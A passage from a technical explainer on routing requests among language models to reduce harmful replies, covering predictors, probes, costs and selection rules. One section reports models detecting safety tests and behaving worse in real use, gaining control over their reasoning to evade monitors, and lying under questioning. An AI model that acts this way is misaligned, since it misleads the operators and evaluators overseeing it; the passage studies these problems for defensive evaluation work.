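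The greedy procedure can miss the best pool. Suppose b fails on six requests, and the candidates are X (safe on requests 1 to 3), Y (safe on 4 to 6) and Z (safe on 2 to 5). With room for two models, the procedure picks Z and then X or Y, which covers five requests, while X and Y together cover all six. But the greedy pool always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best coverage possible for its size. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that a model adds no more coverage to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it. So if the best pool has s models, adding at least one of them would close 1/s or more of the gap between the greedy pool's coverage and the best pool's. The greedy step picks the model that adds the most, so it closes at least that much. After s steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/s)^s of the best coverage, which is less than 1/e.

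The guarantee applies only to coverage. A router still has to choose among the added models, and SATzilla's designers improved their system by removing solvers that it could not choose among reliably. With only one reply per request, a model that fails at random will seem to cover many of b's failures, so the counts should come from repeated replies. Shihab and colleagues also advise testing the router on data that was not used to choose the pool.

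When applied to harm, the procedure would first add a model that refuses everything, because that model is safe on every request where b fails. No other model could then add coverage. An operator can prevent this by setting a limit on over-refusal and excluding every model above it before the search starts.

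## Predicting harm from the text of the request

Once an operator has a pool of models and an outcome table, the router has to predict outcomes for untested requests. The easiest evidence to get is the text of the request, which is available before any model runs. A program can count its words, measure its length, and detect its language and topic.

### From words to a predicted chance of harm

Bhatti and Vaddina built their basic router on word counts. The program drops very common words such as "how" and "the". It then lists every remaining word, and every pair of neighboring words, that occurs in at least two requests. Each term on the list gets one position in a vector, the row of numbers that represents a request. Most positions are zero, because a request contains only a few of the listed terms. For a term that does occur, a common formula for the value is

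(1 + ln c) × ln(N / n),

where c is how often the term occurs in this request, N is the number of requests and n is how many of them contain the term. Rare terms get larger values because they do more to set a request apart. This weighting goes by the name TF-IDF. As a last step the program scales the vector to length 1, so that long requests don't get larger numbers just for being long.

For example, the request "How do I pick a lock?" contains "pick", "lock" and the pair "pick lock". If 8 of 400 requests contain "pick", 4 contain "lock" and 2 contain the pair, the three values are 3.9, 4.6 and 5.3, or 0.49, 0.57 and 0.66 after scaling.

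The next step is a logistic regression for each model in the pool. It turns the vector x into a chance of harm between 0 and 1:

p_m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b_m + w_m · x.

Training chooses the constant b_m and the weights w_m to fit model m's column of the outcome table, with a penalty on large weights. The vector is the same for every model, so any difference between the predictions comes from these fitted numbers. Here are some invented ones for two models:

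| | Value in the vector | Weight for model A | Weight for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick" | 0.49 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "lock" | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| "pick lock" | 0.66 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Constant | | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total (z)** | | **1.2** | **−1.4** |
| **Predicted chance of harm** | | **76%** | **20%** |

The simplest router would send this request to B.

Word counts miss similarities in meaning between requests that use different words. "Open a door without its key" shares no terms with the lock request, so what the router learned from one doesn't help it with the other. An encoder, a language model that outputs numbers instead of text, is meant to fix this. It produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and averaging the lists gives an *embedding*, a vector that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The logistic regressions then use the embedding instead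 of the word counts.

### The most that a signal can give

Whatever features the router uses, they limit how much of the headroom it can capture. Shihab and colleagues prove where the limits lie for right and wrong answers, and the argument is the same for safe and harmful ones. Let Z be the signal, meaning everything the router observes before it chooses, and let h_m(Z) be the probability that model m does harm given that signal. The best possible router picks the model with the lowest h_m(Z) each time. Its gain over the best fixed model is

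G_Z = min_m E[h_m(Z)] − E[min_m h_m(Z)],

where E is the average over requests. The theorem is that

0 ≤ G_Z ≤ headroom.

The gain can't be negative, because a router can always use the best fixed model regardless of the signal. It can't exceed the headroom, because no router can do better than the oracle, which chooses models using the actual outcomes.

The ten requests in the earlier example illustrate both extremes. We assume that they make up all the traffic and that the signal reveals only which of two groups a request belongs to.

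| What the signal separates | Best choice for each group | Harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered from even-numbered requests | A, A | 20% | 0 points |
| Requests 1–3 from 4–10 | B, A | 10% | 10 points |
| Requests 1–2 from 3–10 | B, A | 0% | 20 points |

In the first row, A does harm on one odd-numbered request and one even-numbered request, and no other model does better in either group. The gain is zero whenever the best fixed model is at least tied for safest at every value of the signal. A signal can predict harm very well and still not help choose a model, if it only shows which requests are equally dangerous for all of them.

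The gain equals the full headroom when, at each value of the signal, one model is safe on every request where any model is safe. B is that model for requests 1 and 2, and A is that model for the rest. If models always gave the same reply to the same request, the complete text would also meet this condition, because it would determine every outcome. The theorem therefore sets no useful limit on the gain from using request text. Random replies lower the limit, and the practical difficulty is learning from a few hundred or a few thousand examples which model to choose.

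For that reason, a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the signal contains no useful information. This type of classifier may be unable to express the best rule, or training may not find it. The labels may also be a problem, since choosing a single winner is arbitrary when models tie. Shihab and colleagues avoid that arbitrary choice by predicting a separate probability for each model, as in the lock example.

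Their own results show how misleading one failure could be. Across their four sets of questions, a logistic regression on prompt embeddings chose models that were right 69.3% of the time on average, slightly worse than using the best fixed model for each set (69.9%). An encoder they retrained for the task, using the same prompts, reached 71.9%. This is still weak evidence of a gain, because when they allowed for having tried eleven policies, including the eight that always use one model, the confidence interval for the best policy's gain started at zero on all four sets.

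Proving that a signal is useless requires an upper bound on G_Z, and Shihab and colleagues can compute one only if the signal has a limited number of values, such as topic labels or ranges of length. The best router's share of safe replies is then

Σ_z max_m P(Z = z and m is safe),

and an operator can put a confidence interval around each probability in the sum. With seven topics and 44 models there are 308 of them. If even the upper limit for the gain is tiny, the operator can give up on those seven labels, but the words of the request may still contain something useful.

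### Measurements on HELM

Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well several kinds of features predict harm on the 393 dangerous requests in HELM. They divided the requests into five parts, keeping each of the seven categories whole, and repeatedly trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. Each test therefore used *held-out categories*, which did not appear in training. They computed the AUROC within each test part and averaged the results for each model.

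| Features | Average AUROC | Range for the middle 90% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.526 | 0.327–0.777 |
| MiniLM, a small encoder (22 million parameters) | 0.606 | 0.500–0.710 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.651 | 0.499–0.797 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 596 million parameters | 0.657 | 0.520–0.772 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | 0.683 | 0.508–0.835 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 0.690 | 0.529–0.794 |

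When they shuffled the verdicts at random, word counts scored only 0.505, so the text does contain information about harm. Request length contains very little on average, although it beat word counts on 12 of the 44 models. For some models, its AUROC fell far below 0.5, which means longer requests were riskier in the training categories and safer in the test categories, or the reverse. Some of this is probably noise from small test sets.

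The small encoder did worse than plain word counts, and only an encoder almost thirty times its size matched them. Retraining a small encoder on the outcome table itself, with one output per model, gave 0.667. The largest encoder scored 0.690. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that a router over all 44 models needs 0.684 to beat the deployable baseline on these data. They give the difference little weight because it is small and they ran the encoders at different numerical precisions. At list prices, reading a request with the 8-billion-parameter encoder adds only about 1.2% to the price of a reply from the cheapest model in the pool.

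These are averages, and the results vary widely between models. Word counts predict harm fairly well for some models, but for others the predictions are about as accurate as chance. One badly predicted model can lead the router to choose the wrong model, even when the predictions for the others are good.

It is also unclear how much of this information helps to choose between models. As the clustering of failures suggested, a request that is risky for one model tends to be risky for the rest. Bhatti and Vaddina used text embeddings to predict this shared difficulty, and their scores had an AUROC of 0.651 for harm, the same as the separate word-count predictors. Shared difficulty is practically one number per request. If it accounts for most of what can be predicted from the text, the router is near the lower end of the theorem, where it can predict which requests are dangerous but not which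 model to choose. The match between two averages doesn't prove this, but it is a reason not to treat 0.65 as a measure of how well the router chooses between models.

### Known categories and new ones

When Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests at random rather than by category, the AUROC for word counts rose from 0.651 to 0.856, with the same features, models and verdicts. Every category now appeared in both training and test, so the predictor could learn how often each model responded harmfully in a category and apply that rate to any request that looked as if it belonged there. If a model often reproduces copyrighted text but rarely helps with weapons, words like "lyrics" and "chapter" are enough to rank many pairs of requests correctly. More than half of the random split's improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5, disappears when the test categories are absent from training.

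Part of the drop comes from the way the test works. The seven categories are split into five parts, so each test part contains only one or a few categories. The predictor therefore mostly has to rank requests within a category, which is harder than predicting differences between categories. The text processing also had a small flaw, because the list of terms came from all 393 requests, including those in the test. Using only the training requests for the list lowered the two figures slightly, to 0.642 and 0.855.

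Bhatti and Vaddina consider it legitimate for a predictor to recognize a request's category if future requests will come from the categories in the outcome table. In that case, 0.856 is the relevant figure. If people bring new kinds of request, as hostile users do, the operator should expect something closer to 0.651. Real traffic will usually include both, so an operator needs to know what share of requests falls outside the known categories.

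Detectors of malicious prompts have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 data sets of attacks and ordinary requests. The AUROC was 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 when each data set was held out in turn. Eleven of the sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could infer the label of a prompt in those sets by recognizing its source, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap. The classifiers used a model's internal activity, which a black-box router can't access, so richer features alone do not solve the problem.

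### A lookup by task type

If a request's category is this informative, an operator might skip the classifier and assign one model to each category. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea on general tasks. Fourteen models answered 98 items, each in English, Korean and Hindi, for a total of 294 queries. The items covered seven task types, including mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Automatic checks marked every answer right or wrong.

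| Rule for choosing a model | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 249 |
| One model per language | 254 |
| One model per task type | 268 |
| One model per task type and language | 271 |
| Oracle | 280 |

The oracle answered 31 more queries than the best single model, and the lookup on task type recovered 19 of them. Nine of the remaining twelve were coding problems. A lookup on language alone recovered five, and adding language to the task-type lookup recovered only three more. These results are limited evidence about language, because most of the Korean and Hindi queries were machine translations of English ones.

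Lee fitted the lookup on the same 294 queries used to score it. For each task type, the lookup uses whichever of fourteen models scored best on 42 queries. That score may be partly luck, so the lookup would probably recover less on new queries. Chance affected the results, since 5.4% of the individual marks changed when Lee repeated the whole experiment with identical settings. Counting only answers that were right both times, the lookup recovered 21 of 29, but this was still measured on the queries used to fit it. Each task type also came from a single source, so the lookup may depend on features of those data sets rather than on the kind of task. Lee also supplied the correct task type for every query, while a deployed router would have to infer it and would sometimes be wrong.

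The study measures correct answers, and the share could be quite different for harm. HarmBench gives one indication. Its coarse label is the method of attack, and the headroom for pairs of models was about six harmful replies per hundred requests. Bhatti and Vaddina's figures imply that a router with perfect data on how each model performs against each attack method, but no information about the individual request, would prevent about one of those six, or a sixth of the headroom, compared with Lee's three-fifths. The comparison is rough, because a pair of models offers less choice than fourteen and some of the headroom for individual requests is due to luck.

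Commercial routers already behave much like lookup tables. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings, on cost and accuracy rather than harm. Most sent nearly all queries from a given data source to one model, with little or no regard for difficulty. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that a router sent even simple code, mathematics and translation queries to the stronger model, although the weaker one answered them equally well. Wang and colleagues warn that such a router depends on the mix of its training data. If the mathematics questions in training are hard, it learns to use a strong model for all mathematics, however trivial. A safety router trained mainly on dangerous medical requests could similarly treat every medical question as dangerous and send it to the model that refuses most.

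Routers built to save money also treat sensitive topics differently, although they weren't designed to. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) compared sensitive requests with others of similar length. RouteLLM, which chooses between a strong and a weak model, sent harassment requests to the strong model 32 percentage points less often than the comparison requests, and self-harm requests 24 points less often. It sent sexual and violent requests there slightly more often. A second router, Not Diamond, favored the weak model for all of these topics. An operator who adds a cost-saving router may therefore unknowingly change which model handles self-harm requests, and can find out only by testing the router on such requests.

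## Probing the models from outside

A request's text is the same for every model, so a text-based router has to rely on past results for information about each model. A probe collects new evidence, as SATzilla's short trial runs did. An operator can probe a language model by starting it on the real request or by asking it something else, but the model returns text, and the router needs a way to turn that text into a number.

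In principle an extra signal can't hurt. If Z is the text of the request and P is the result of a probe, then in the notation of the last section

G_(Z,P) ≥ G_Z,

because the best possible router can ignore P whenever it is useless. A real router has to learn from a limited outcome table how to use P, and the operator has to pay for it.

### Drafts and repeated samples

The closest equivalent to a solver's trial run is a short draft. The router sends the request to every candidate model, stops each reply after perhaps 50 tokens, and gives the fragments to an automated judge, which scores how dangerous each one looks. The router learns from past cases how often fragments with a given score led to harmful replies. Most providers charge several times as much for output as for input, so stopping early saves most of the cost of a full reply.

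Cutting off an ordinary reply doesn't change what the model writes before the cut, but asking for a short answer changes the request. The short answer may be safer than the full one would have been, as it was for the SCRouterBench model that scored best on security at 120 tokens. Cut-off drafts can also mislead. A reply may open with a warning and give the dangerous instructions after the cut, and a model that reasons first may reach the limit before it starts its answer. If the service asks the chosen model to start over instead of continuing its draft, the model can write a different reply from the one the judge read, because it chooses words partly at random.

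Another probe sends the same request to the same model several times and measures how much the replies differ. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested two versions of this as predictors of whether an answer is correct. One, self-consistency, takes ten samples and looks at how they are spread over the possible answers. The other, semantic entropy, first groups the samples that mean the same thing and then computes

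H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. If all ten samples agree, H is 0. If seven give one answer and three another, it is 0.61.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency was close to guessing on mathematics and programming problems (AUROC 0.50 to 0.52). On open questions of fact, where the team also tested three LLaMA3 models, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. Semantic entropy did well on the mathematics problems for GPT-3.5 (0.75) but much worse for GPT-4o-mini (0.55).

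Consistency is a poor substitute for safety, because a model that helps with a burglary every time it is asked is also consistent. A safety router would need a judge to count the harmful replies, and a small sample can easily miss rare harm. A model that responds harmfully to a request 10% of the time will still give ten safe replies in a row 35% of the time. An operator who has ten judged replies could also send the user one that the judge passed. Repeated samples are therefore more useful for building the outcome table than for choosing a model while a user waits.

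### Other models' replies to the same request

The strongest predictor of harm that Bhatti and Vaddina built is the one that uses no text at all and scores a HELM request by its difficulty for the other 43 models. Its AUROC is 0.799, against 0.651 for the text embeddings that they trained to predict the same difficulty. Measured from the 0.5 of pure guessing, the text therefore carries about half as much information as the other models' outcomes:

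(0.651 − 0.5) / (0.799 − 0.5) ≈ 0.50.

Nobody could deploy this predictor as a router, because it needs judged replies from 43 models to the request the router is about to assign. An operator who already had those replies would not need a prediction.

It would also choose badly. Suppose the difficulty estimate for each model is the share of the other models that did harm. On request 1 in the earlier ten-request example, A and C are harmful and B is safe. A and C each score 50%, because one of the two other models did harm, and B scores 100%, because both did. A router that picks the lowest score would pick A or C. This happens on every request where the models differ, because leaving out a harmful model's own result lowers its score. So a predictor can have an AUROC of 0.8 for the typical model and still pick a harmful model whenever there is one.

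Bhatti and Vaddina treat the figure as a diagnostic rather than a limit on what a router could achieve. A predictor that knew each request's label would score 1.0. The estimate of difficulty is also rough, because it rests on only 43 outcomes.

A practical version would consult two or three small, inexpensive models. The router sends them the request, notes which of them refuse, and adds the results to the features for each candidate. If they disagree, the request is probably borderline. That warning helps the router choose only if the small models' behavior indicates something different about each candidate. For example, one small model's refusals might predict A's refusals well and B's badly. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two versions of the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts, while unrelated models matched less closely. A small model related to a candidate should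 therefore be a better guide to its behavior than an unrelated one. But all of the models in the experiment had one billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well a small model predicts the behavior of a much larger related one.

### Reference prompts for a new model

A newly released model has no column in the outcome table. An operator can profile it without running the full set of tests by sending it a fixed set of reference prompts, such as 50 dangerous requests, and having a judge score the replies. The pattern of results serves as the model's profile. The operator needs to do this only once for each model version, not for each request.

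To use a profile, the router needs a predictor that takes a description of the model as well as a description of the request. Researchers call this an assessor. A simple one has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(x) + b(v) + u(x) · v,

where x is the request, v is the model's profile and p is the chance of harm. The first term is the difficulty of the request and the second is the model's general level of caution. The last term allows models with a certain profile to be weak on certain kinds of request. Without it, the formula is the additive null model described earlier, under which the same model is best for every request. An assessor can therefore predict harm well for a model it has never seen and still be useless for routing. To test one fairly, its designers have to keep whole models out of training, as well as whole categories of request.

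Profiles are very good at telling models apart. Chang and colleagues recognized a pretraining run from only 50 prompts. Sam and colleagues used answers to follow-up questions as the profile, and a linear classifier separated GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. It also separated a LLaMA model from a copy whose weights were stored less precisely, which providers do to save memory (AUROC 0.97 to 0.99). An operator could use such a classifier to detect when a provider has replaced or compressed a model without announcing it.

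The same method can detect hidden instructions. When Sam and colleagues told GPT models to answer questions wrongly, a classifier distinguished them from models with helpful instructions 87% to 93% of the time. It was right at least 99% of the time when the instruction was to plant bugs in code, but only 54% when the added instruction was to be a "helpful and cautious assistant". The team counts this low accuracy as robustness, because the classifier does not flag a harmless change. For a safety router it could be a weakness, since an instruction to be cautious may well change which requests a model refuses.

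Recognizing a model is also easier than estimating how safe it is. If a model gives a harmful reply to 20% of dangerous requests, an estimate from 50 prompts has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Such an estimate is too imprecise to rank two models whose rates are 5 points apart, and far too imprecise to identify the kinds of request each model handles badly.

### Follow-up questions

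Questioning a model after it has replied began as a method of lie detection. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under normal conditions. They collected 1,280 lies from GPT-3.5 by instructing it to lie, and as many honest answers. After each answer, they asked the same 48 yes-or-no questions, all unrelated to its subject. Half were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Ten were simple questions of fact, and fourteen had no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. They returned to the original conversation before each question so that one answer couldn't influence the next. A logistic regression turned the 48 answers into a probability that the model had lied.

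The detector separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on topics outside its training data, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also worked on models it was not trained on, reaching 0.88 for Alpaca-7B and 0.80 for Vicuna-7B. It did less well on realistic lies. When GPT-3.5 played roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the AUROC was 0.76. When the model gave a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Replacing the yes-or-no answers with the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" raised this to 0.74.

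The detector seems to measure a model's disposition to lie more than whether a particular answer is false. Its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie again later in the conversation. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. A safety router that used such questions could similarly miss a harmful reply from a model that is otherwise behaving well. The right cut-off for calling something a lie also varied between settings, and an operator needs labeled data to find it. This makes the detector harder to use in a router, which has to compare scores across models.

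Sam and colleagues broadened the method to predict whether an answer is correct. The model first answers the request. The program then asks about 50 follow-up questions, most of them written by GPT-4, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For question j it records

z_j = P(yes | request, answer, question j),

the model's own probability for "yes" as against "no". A linear classifier combines these values with a few related ones, such as the model's confidence before and after it sees its answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers.

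| Task | LLaMA3 (three sizes) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.89–0.96 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.70–0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CS QA (common sense) | 0.72–0.96 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.53–0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 0.60–0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DHate (recognizing hate speech) | 0.79–0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
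| GSM8K (mathematics) | | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Code Contests | | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The LLaMA models have all the highest scores. On the seven tasks with results for both families, the median score is 0.83 for LLaMA3 and 0.68 for the GPT models, which are available only as a rented service. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy predicted the GPT models' errors slightly better than the follow-up questions did.

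The classifiers lose some accuracy on new material, though they still scored higher there than every alternative in the study. For the largest LLaMA model, a classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.95 for one trained on Natural Questions itself. A classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, compared with 0.89 for one trained on SQuAD. A classifier trained on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter one. A new kind of attack would be a harder test for a router than these changes, which were only from one set of factual questions to another and between sizes of the same model.

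Some providers don't reveal probabilities. The operator then has to ask each question k times and use the share of "yes" answers. Sam and colleagues prove that with n training examples the classifier's weights approach the right values at the rate

1/√n + √n/k.

The second term grows with n, so an operator who quadruples the training set must double k to keep that term from growing. In the paper's test on GPT-3.5, sampling lowered AUROC by less than two points.

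The main obstacle for a router is that the questions come after the answer, so an operator comparing five models has to pay for five complete replies first. The method suits a service that lets one model answer, checks the reply, and switches to another model if the reply looks bad. Neither study measured refusals or harmful replies to dangerous requests. The closest task, DHate, tests whether a model can recognize hate speech, but a model that recognizes it may still write it on request.

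### Self-reports

It would be much cheaper to ask each model, before it answers, whether its reply will be good. Sam and colleagues tested this too, using the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked about its confidence. The AUROC for confidence before answering was below 0.60 in 34 of 39 combinations of model and task. Asking again after the model had seen its answer helped, but only 16 combinations exceeded 0.60. Having a model explain its reasoning before stating its confidence did no better on the one task where they tried it. All five models are old by 2026 standards, and they were predicting correctness, so newer models might predict their own refusals better.

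Direct questions are least reliable when a model has been told to deceive. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", it never admitted lying, and it repeated the lie under questioning in more than 80% of cases.

But a router doesn't have to believe a self-report to use it. It can treat the statement as one more feature and learn from independently judged outcomes what usually follows it. Suppose an operator asks two models whether they would handle each dangerous request safely, and a separate judge scores what they actually do, with these invented results:

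| | Harmful replies after "yes" | Harmful replies after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 30% |
| Model B | 4% | 8% |

When A answers "yes" and B answers "no", a router that takes the answers at face value sends the request to A, with a 15% chance of harm, while a router that has learned the rates sends it to B, with an 8% chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to its behavior, training gives them a weight near zero. Even answers that are wrong more often than right can be useful if they are wrong in a consistent way. The follow-up questions use this approach. Together, they predicted correct answers better than the single confidence question asked after the answer in all 39 combinations, although in one case the difference was negligible.

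The judge has to be independent, because a model that scores its own replies could make its statements look accurate. The link also has to hold in use as it did in testing, and here self-reports are more fragile than word counts. A model's output can depend on whether the situation looks like a test. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of an operator's test requests and gives harmful replies to 2% of those, but to 17% of the requests it takes for real. The measured rate is

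0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%.

If no request looks like a test once the service is running, the true rate is 17%. A router that learned to trust this model's assurances based on the 5% rate would keep choosing it over a model with a true rate of 10%.

Models are getting better at recognizing tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

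A model may also control what it reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) had reported that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and with training on text that other models have written. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several of the properties that allow outsiders to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some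 are weakening faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), mentions that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, and that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

These findings mostly concern reasoning and actions, not a router's yes-or-no questions. But a short answer is presumably no harder to control than a long chain of reasoning. Bhatti and Vaddina likewise found that a model's expressed recognition of danger can be an unreliable signal.

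An operator can reduce the problem by learning the link from judged samples of real traffic and checking it again whenever a model changes. Questions with no right answer may also help, because it isn't obvious how a deceptive model should answer them. Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies told in role-plays with an AUROC of 0.81 when they used only such questions, with the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and 0.64 when they used questions of fact. They could not explain why the questions with no right answer worked, so it is hard to predict whether they would work on a newer model.

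### What probing costs

Suppose a pool has five models with the same prices, and each charges five times as much for a token of output as for a token of input. The average request has 109 tokens, as in Bhatti and Vaddina's data, and a reply has 300. If a token of input costs one unit, a reply costs 109 + 5 × 300 = 1,609 units. A draft of 50 tokens costs 109 + 5 × 50 = 359. A judge at the same prices, with 200 tokens of instructions, has to read 359 tokens and write one, which costs another 364. Five judged drafts therefore cost 3,615 units, or 2.2 times the price of a reply. The same arithmetic, with 15 tokens for each follow-up question and one for each answer, gives these costs on top of the reply the user gets:

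| Probe | Extra cost per request, in replies |
|---|---|
| Judged 50-token draft from each model | 2.2 |
| Judged full replies from two other models | 2.8 |
| Full reply and ten follow-up questions, each model | 17 |
| Ten full replies from each model, not judged | 49 |
| Full reply and fifty follow-up questions, each model | 71 |
| Fifty reference prompts, ten judged replies to each, spread over 100,000 requests | 0.03 |

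Many providers charge less to reread the same text, which would make the follow-up questions much cheaper, but not the four extra replies. By comparison, reading the request with a large text encoder costs about 1% as much as one reply.

Whether the drafts are worth the cost of 2.2 replies per request depends on how many requests are dangerous. Suppose that 1% are, and that the drafts prevent two harmful replies per hundred dangerous requests. Over 10,000 requests, the drafts would prevent two harmful replies and cost as much as about 22,000 ordinary ones. Bhatti and Vaddina's figures imply that a 300-token reply costs about $0.00009 from the cheapest model in their pool and about $0.02 from the most expensive, so each harmful reply prevented would cost about $1 at the low price and more than $200 at the high one. If the router first uses the text to pick out the riskiest 5% of requests and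 probes only those, the drafts cost a twentieth as much, but the router misses any dangerous request that the text predictor rates as harmless.

Probes also take time. Sam and colleagues measured the delay for LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD. Asking up to ten follow-up questions took 0.17 seconds and gave most of the benefit, with an AUROC of about 0.90, while asking all fifty took 0.89 seconds and gave 0.95. Semantic entropy took 2.44 seconds and was barely better than guessing.

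Algorithm selection has a precise way to decide when computing features uses too much of the budget. In *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection*, van der Blom and Vermetten (2026) studied programs that search for the best point of a function they can only evaluate, one point at a time. The function has no text to read, so the selector has to use some of its evaluations on sample points to compute features. The chosen algorithm gets the remaining evaluations, while the best fixed algorithm gets the whole budget. They compared the two in 1,440 scenarios, varying the functions, the pool of algorithms, the total budget and the share used for features.

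Selection beat the best fixed algorithm in most scenarios, even with as much as a quarter of the budget spent on features. But performance typically rose with the first evaluations spent on features and then fell as the chosen algorithm ran short. In one scenario with 5,000 evaluations in total, spending half of them on features left the selector clearly behind the best fixed algorithm on one of the functions. To measure the effect, van der Blom and Vermetten split the selector's loss into two parts:

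oracle with full budget − selector = (oracle with full budget − oracle with remaining budget) + (oracle with remaining budget − selector).

Part of the loss comes from computing the features, and the rest comes from choosing badly. On the three sets of functions, the features accounted for 11%, 22% and 28% of the loss on average. Bad choices accounted for more, so reducing the computation needed for probing would not by itself have closed most of the gap.

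On one set of functions, choosing among all 22 algorithms for each function almost always did worse than always using the single best one, no matter how much effort went into computing features. That algorithm was already very good on most functions, and the selector couldn't predict the few exceptions. With four algorithms picked for their different strengths, selection often gave small gains. A pool of language models with one very safe member resembles the pool of 22, so probing is least likely to help there.

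The comparison with language models isn't exact, because a probe doesn't shorten the user's reply. It does use money and time that the operator could spend in other ways, so a fair test of a probing router would give its competitor the same budget. If five drafts and their judge cost as much as two extra replies, the router should have to beat a single model that costs about three times as much per reply, as well as the best fixed model in its own pool.

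## Turning predictions into a choice

A router still needs a rule for choosing a model after it has read the request and perhaps probed some models. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules, mostly to find the model most likely to answer correctly. The same rules can be used to choose the safest model if the outcome table records harm instead of wrong answers, but nearly all comparisons of the rules measure correctness.

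### Four kinds of selector

The router in the lock-picking example used the most direct rule, which is to predict each model's chance of harm from the request's features and pick the model with the lowest chance. An operator can add a model by fitting one more predictor, without changing the others.

The rule's weakness is that picking the lowest prediction favors models whose risk the predictors underestimate. Suppose 44 models all have a true risk of 10% on a request, and the predictions miss by about 3 points in either direction, independently of each other. The lowest of the 44 predictions will average about 3.4%. The router then picks a model because of a prediction error, and that model's actual risk is about three times its predicted risk.

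Nearest-neighbor routing needs no fitted predictors. It uses the new request's embedding to find the k most similar requests in the outcome table, then averages the verdicts on each model's replies to them. If A gave a harmful reply to four of the ten most similar requests and B to one, the estimates are 40% and 10%, and the router picks B. New rows in the table take effect immediately, without retraining.

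Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared this method with linear models, neural networks and more elaborate designs, and found that a well-tuned version matched or beat them. It works because similar requests tend to suit the same models. The method is harder to use when harm is rare. A model that responds harmfully 3.3% of the time, like the safest in the HELM pool, will have no harmful responses among ten neighbors about 71% of the time, but a model three times as harmful will often have none either, which leaves the two tied. An operator can reduce ties by using more neighbors, but the extra ones resemble the request less, and the estimates move toward each model's overall average.

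A pairwise selector has a classifier for every pair of models. Each classifier uses the request's features to vote for one of its two models, and the router picks the model with the most votes. Three models need three classifiers, and 44 models need 946. In training, each past request is weighted by how much worse the wrong choice would have been. Suppose A gave harmful replies in nine of ten trials of one request and B in one of ten, while on another request A gave five and B gave four. The first request gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.1, so an error on the first counts eight times as much. Requests on which the two models tie get no weight, which avoids having to label them arbitrarily. In the table of ten requests, the classifier for A and B would learn only from requests 1 to 5. Later versions of SATzilla choose solvers this way, using differences in running time as weights. A safety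 router could also give more weight to severe harm.

Item-response models come from the theory of school and psychological tests. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for requests that need tools, explains the analogy: each model is a test-taker and each request is a test item. In a version for safety, the chance of a safe reply is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability to stay safe, b is how difficult the request is, and a is how sharply the request separates able models from weak ones. *IRT-Router* (2025) points out that the theory assumes monotonicity, meaning that a higher ability always gives a better predicted result. With a single ability per model, a router that considers only safety would therefore never switch, as under the additive null model.

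Switching requires several abilities for each model and a matching list of demands for each request. The router multiplies each demand by the model's corresponding ability and adds up the results. Here is an invented example with two skills:

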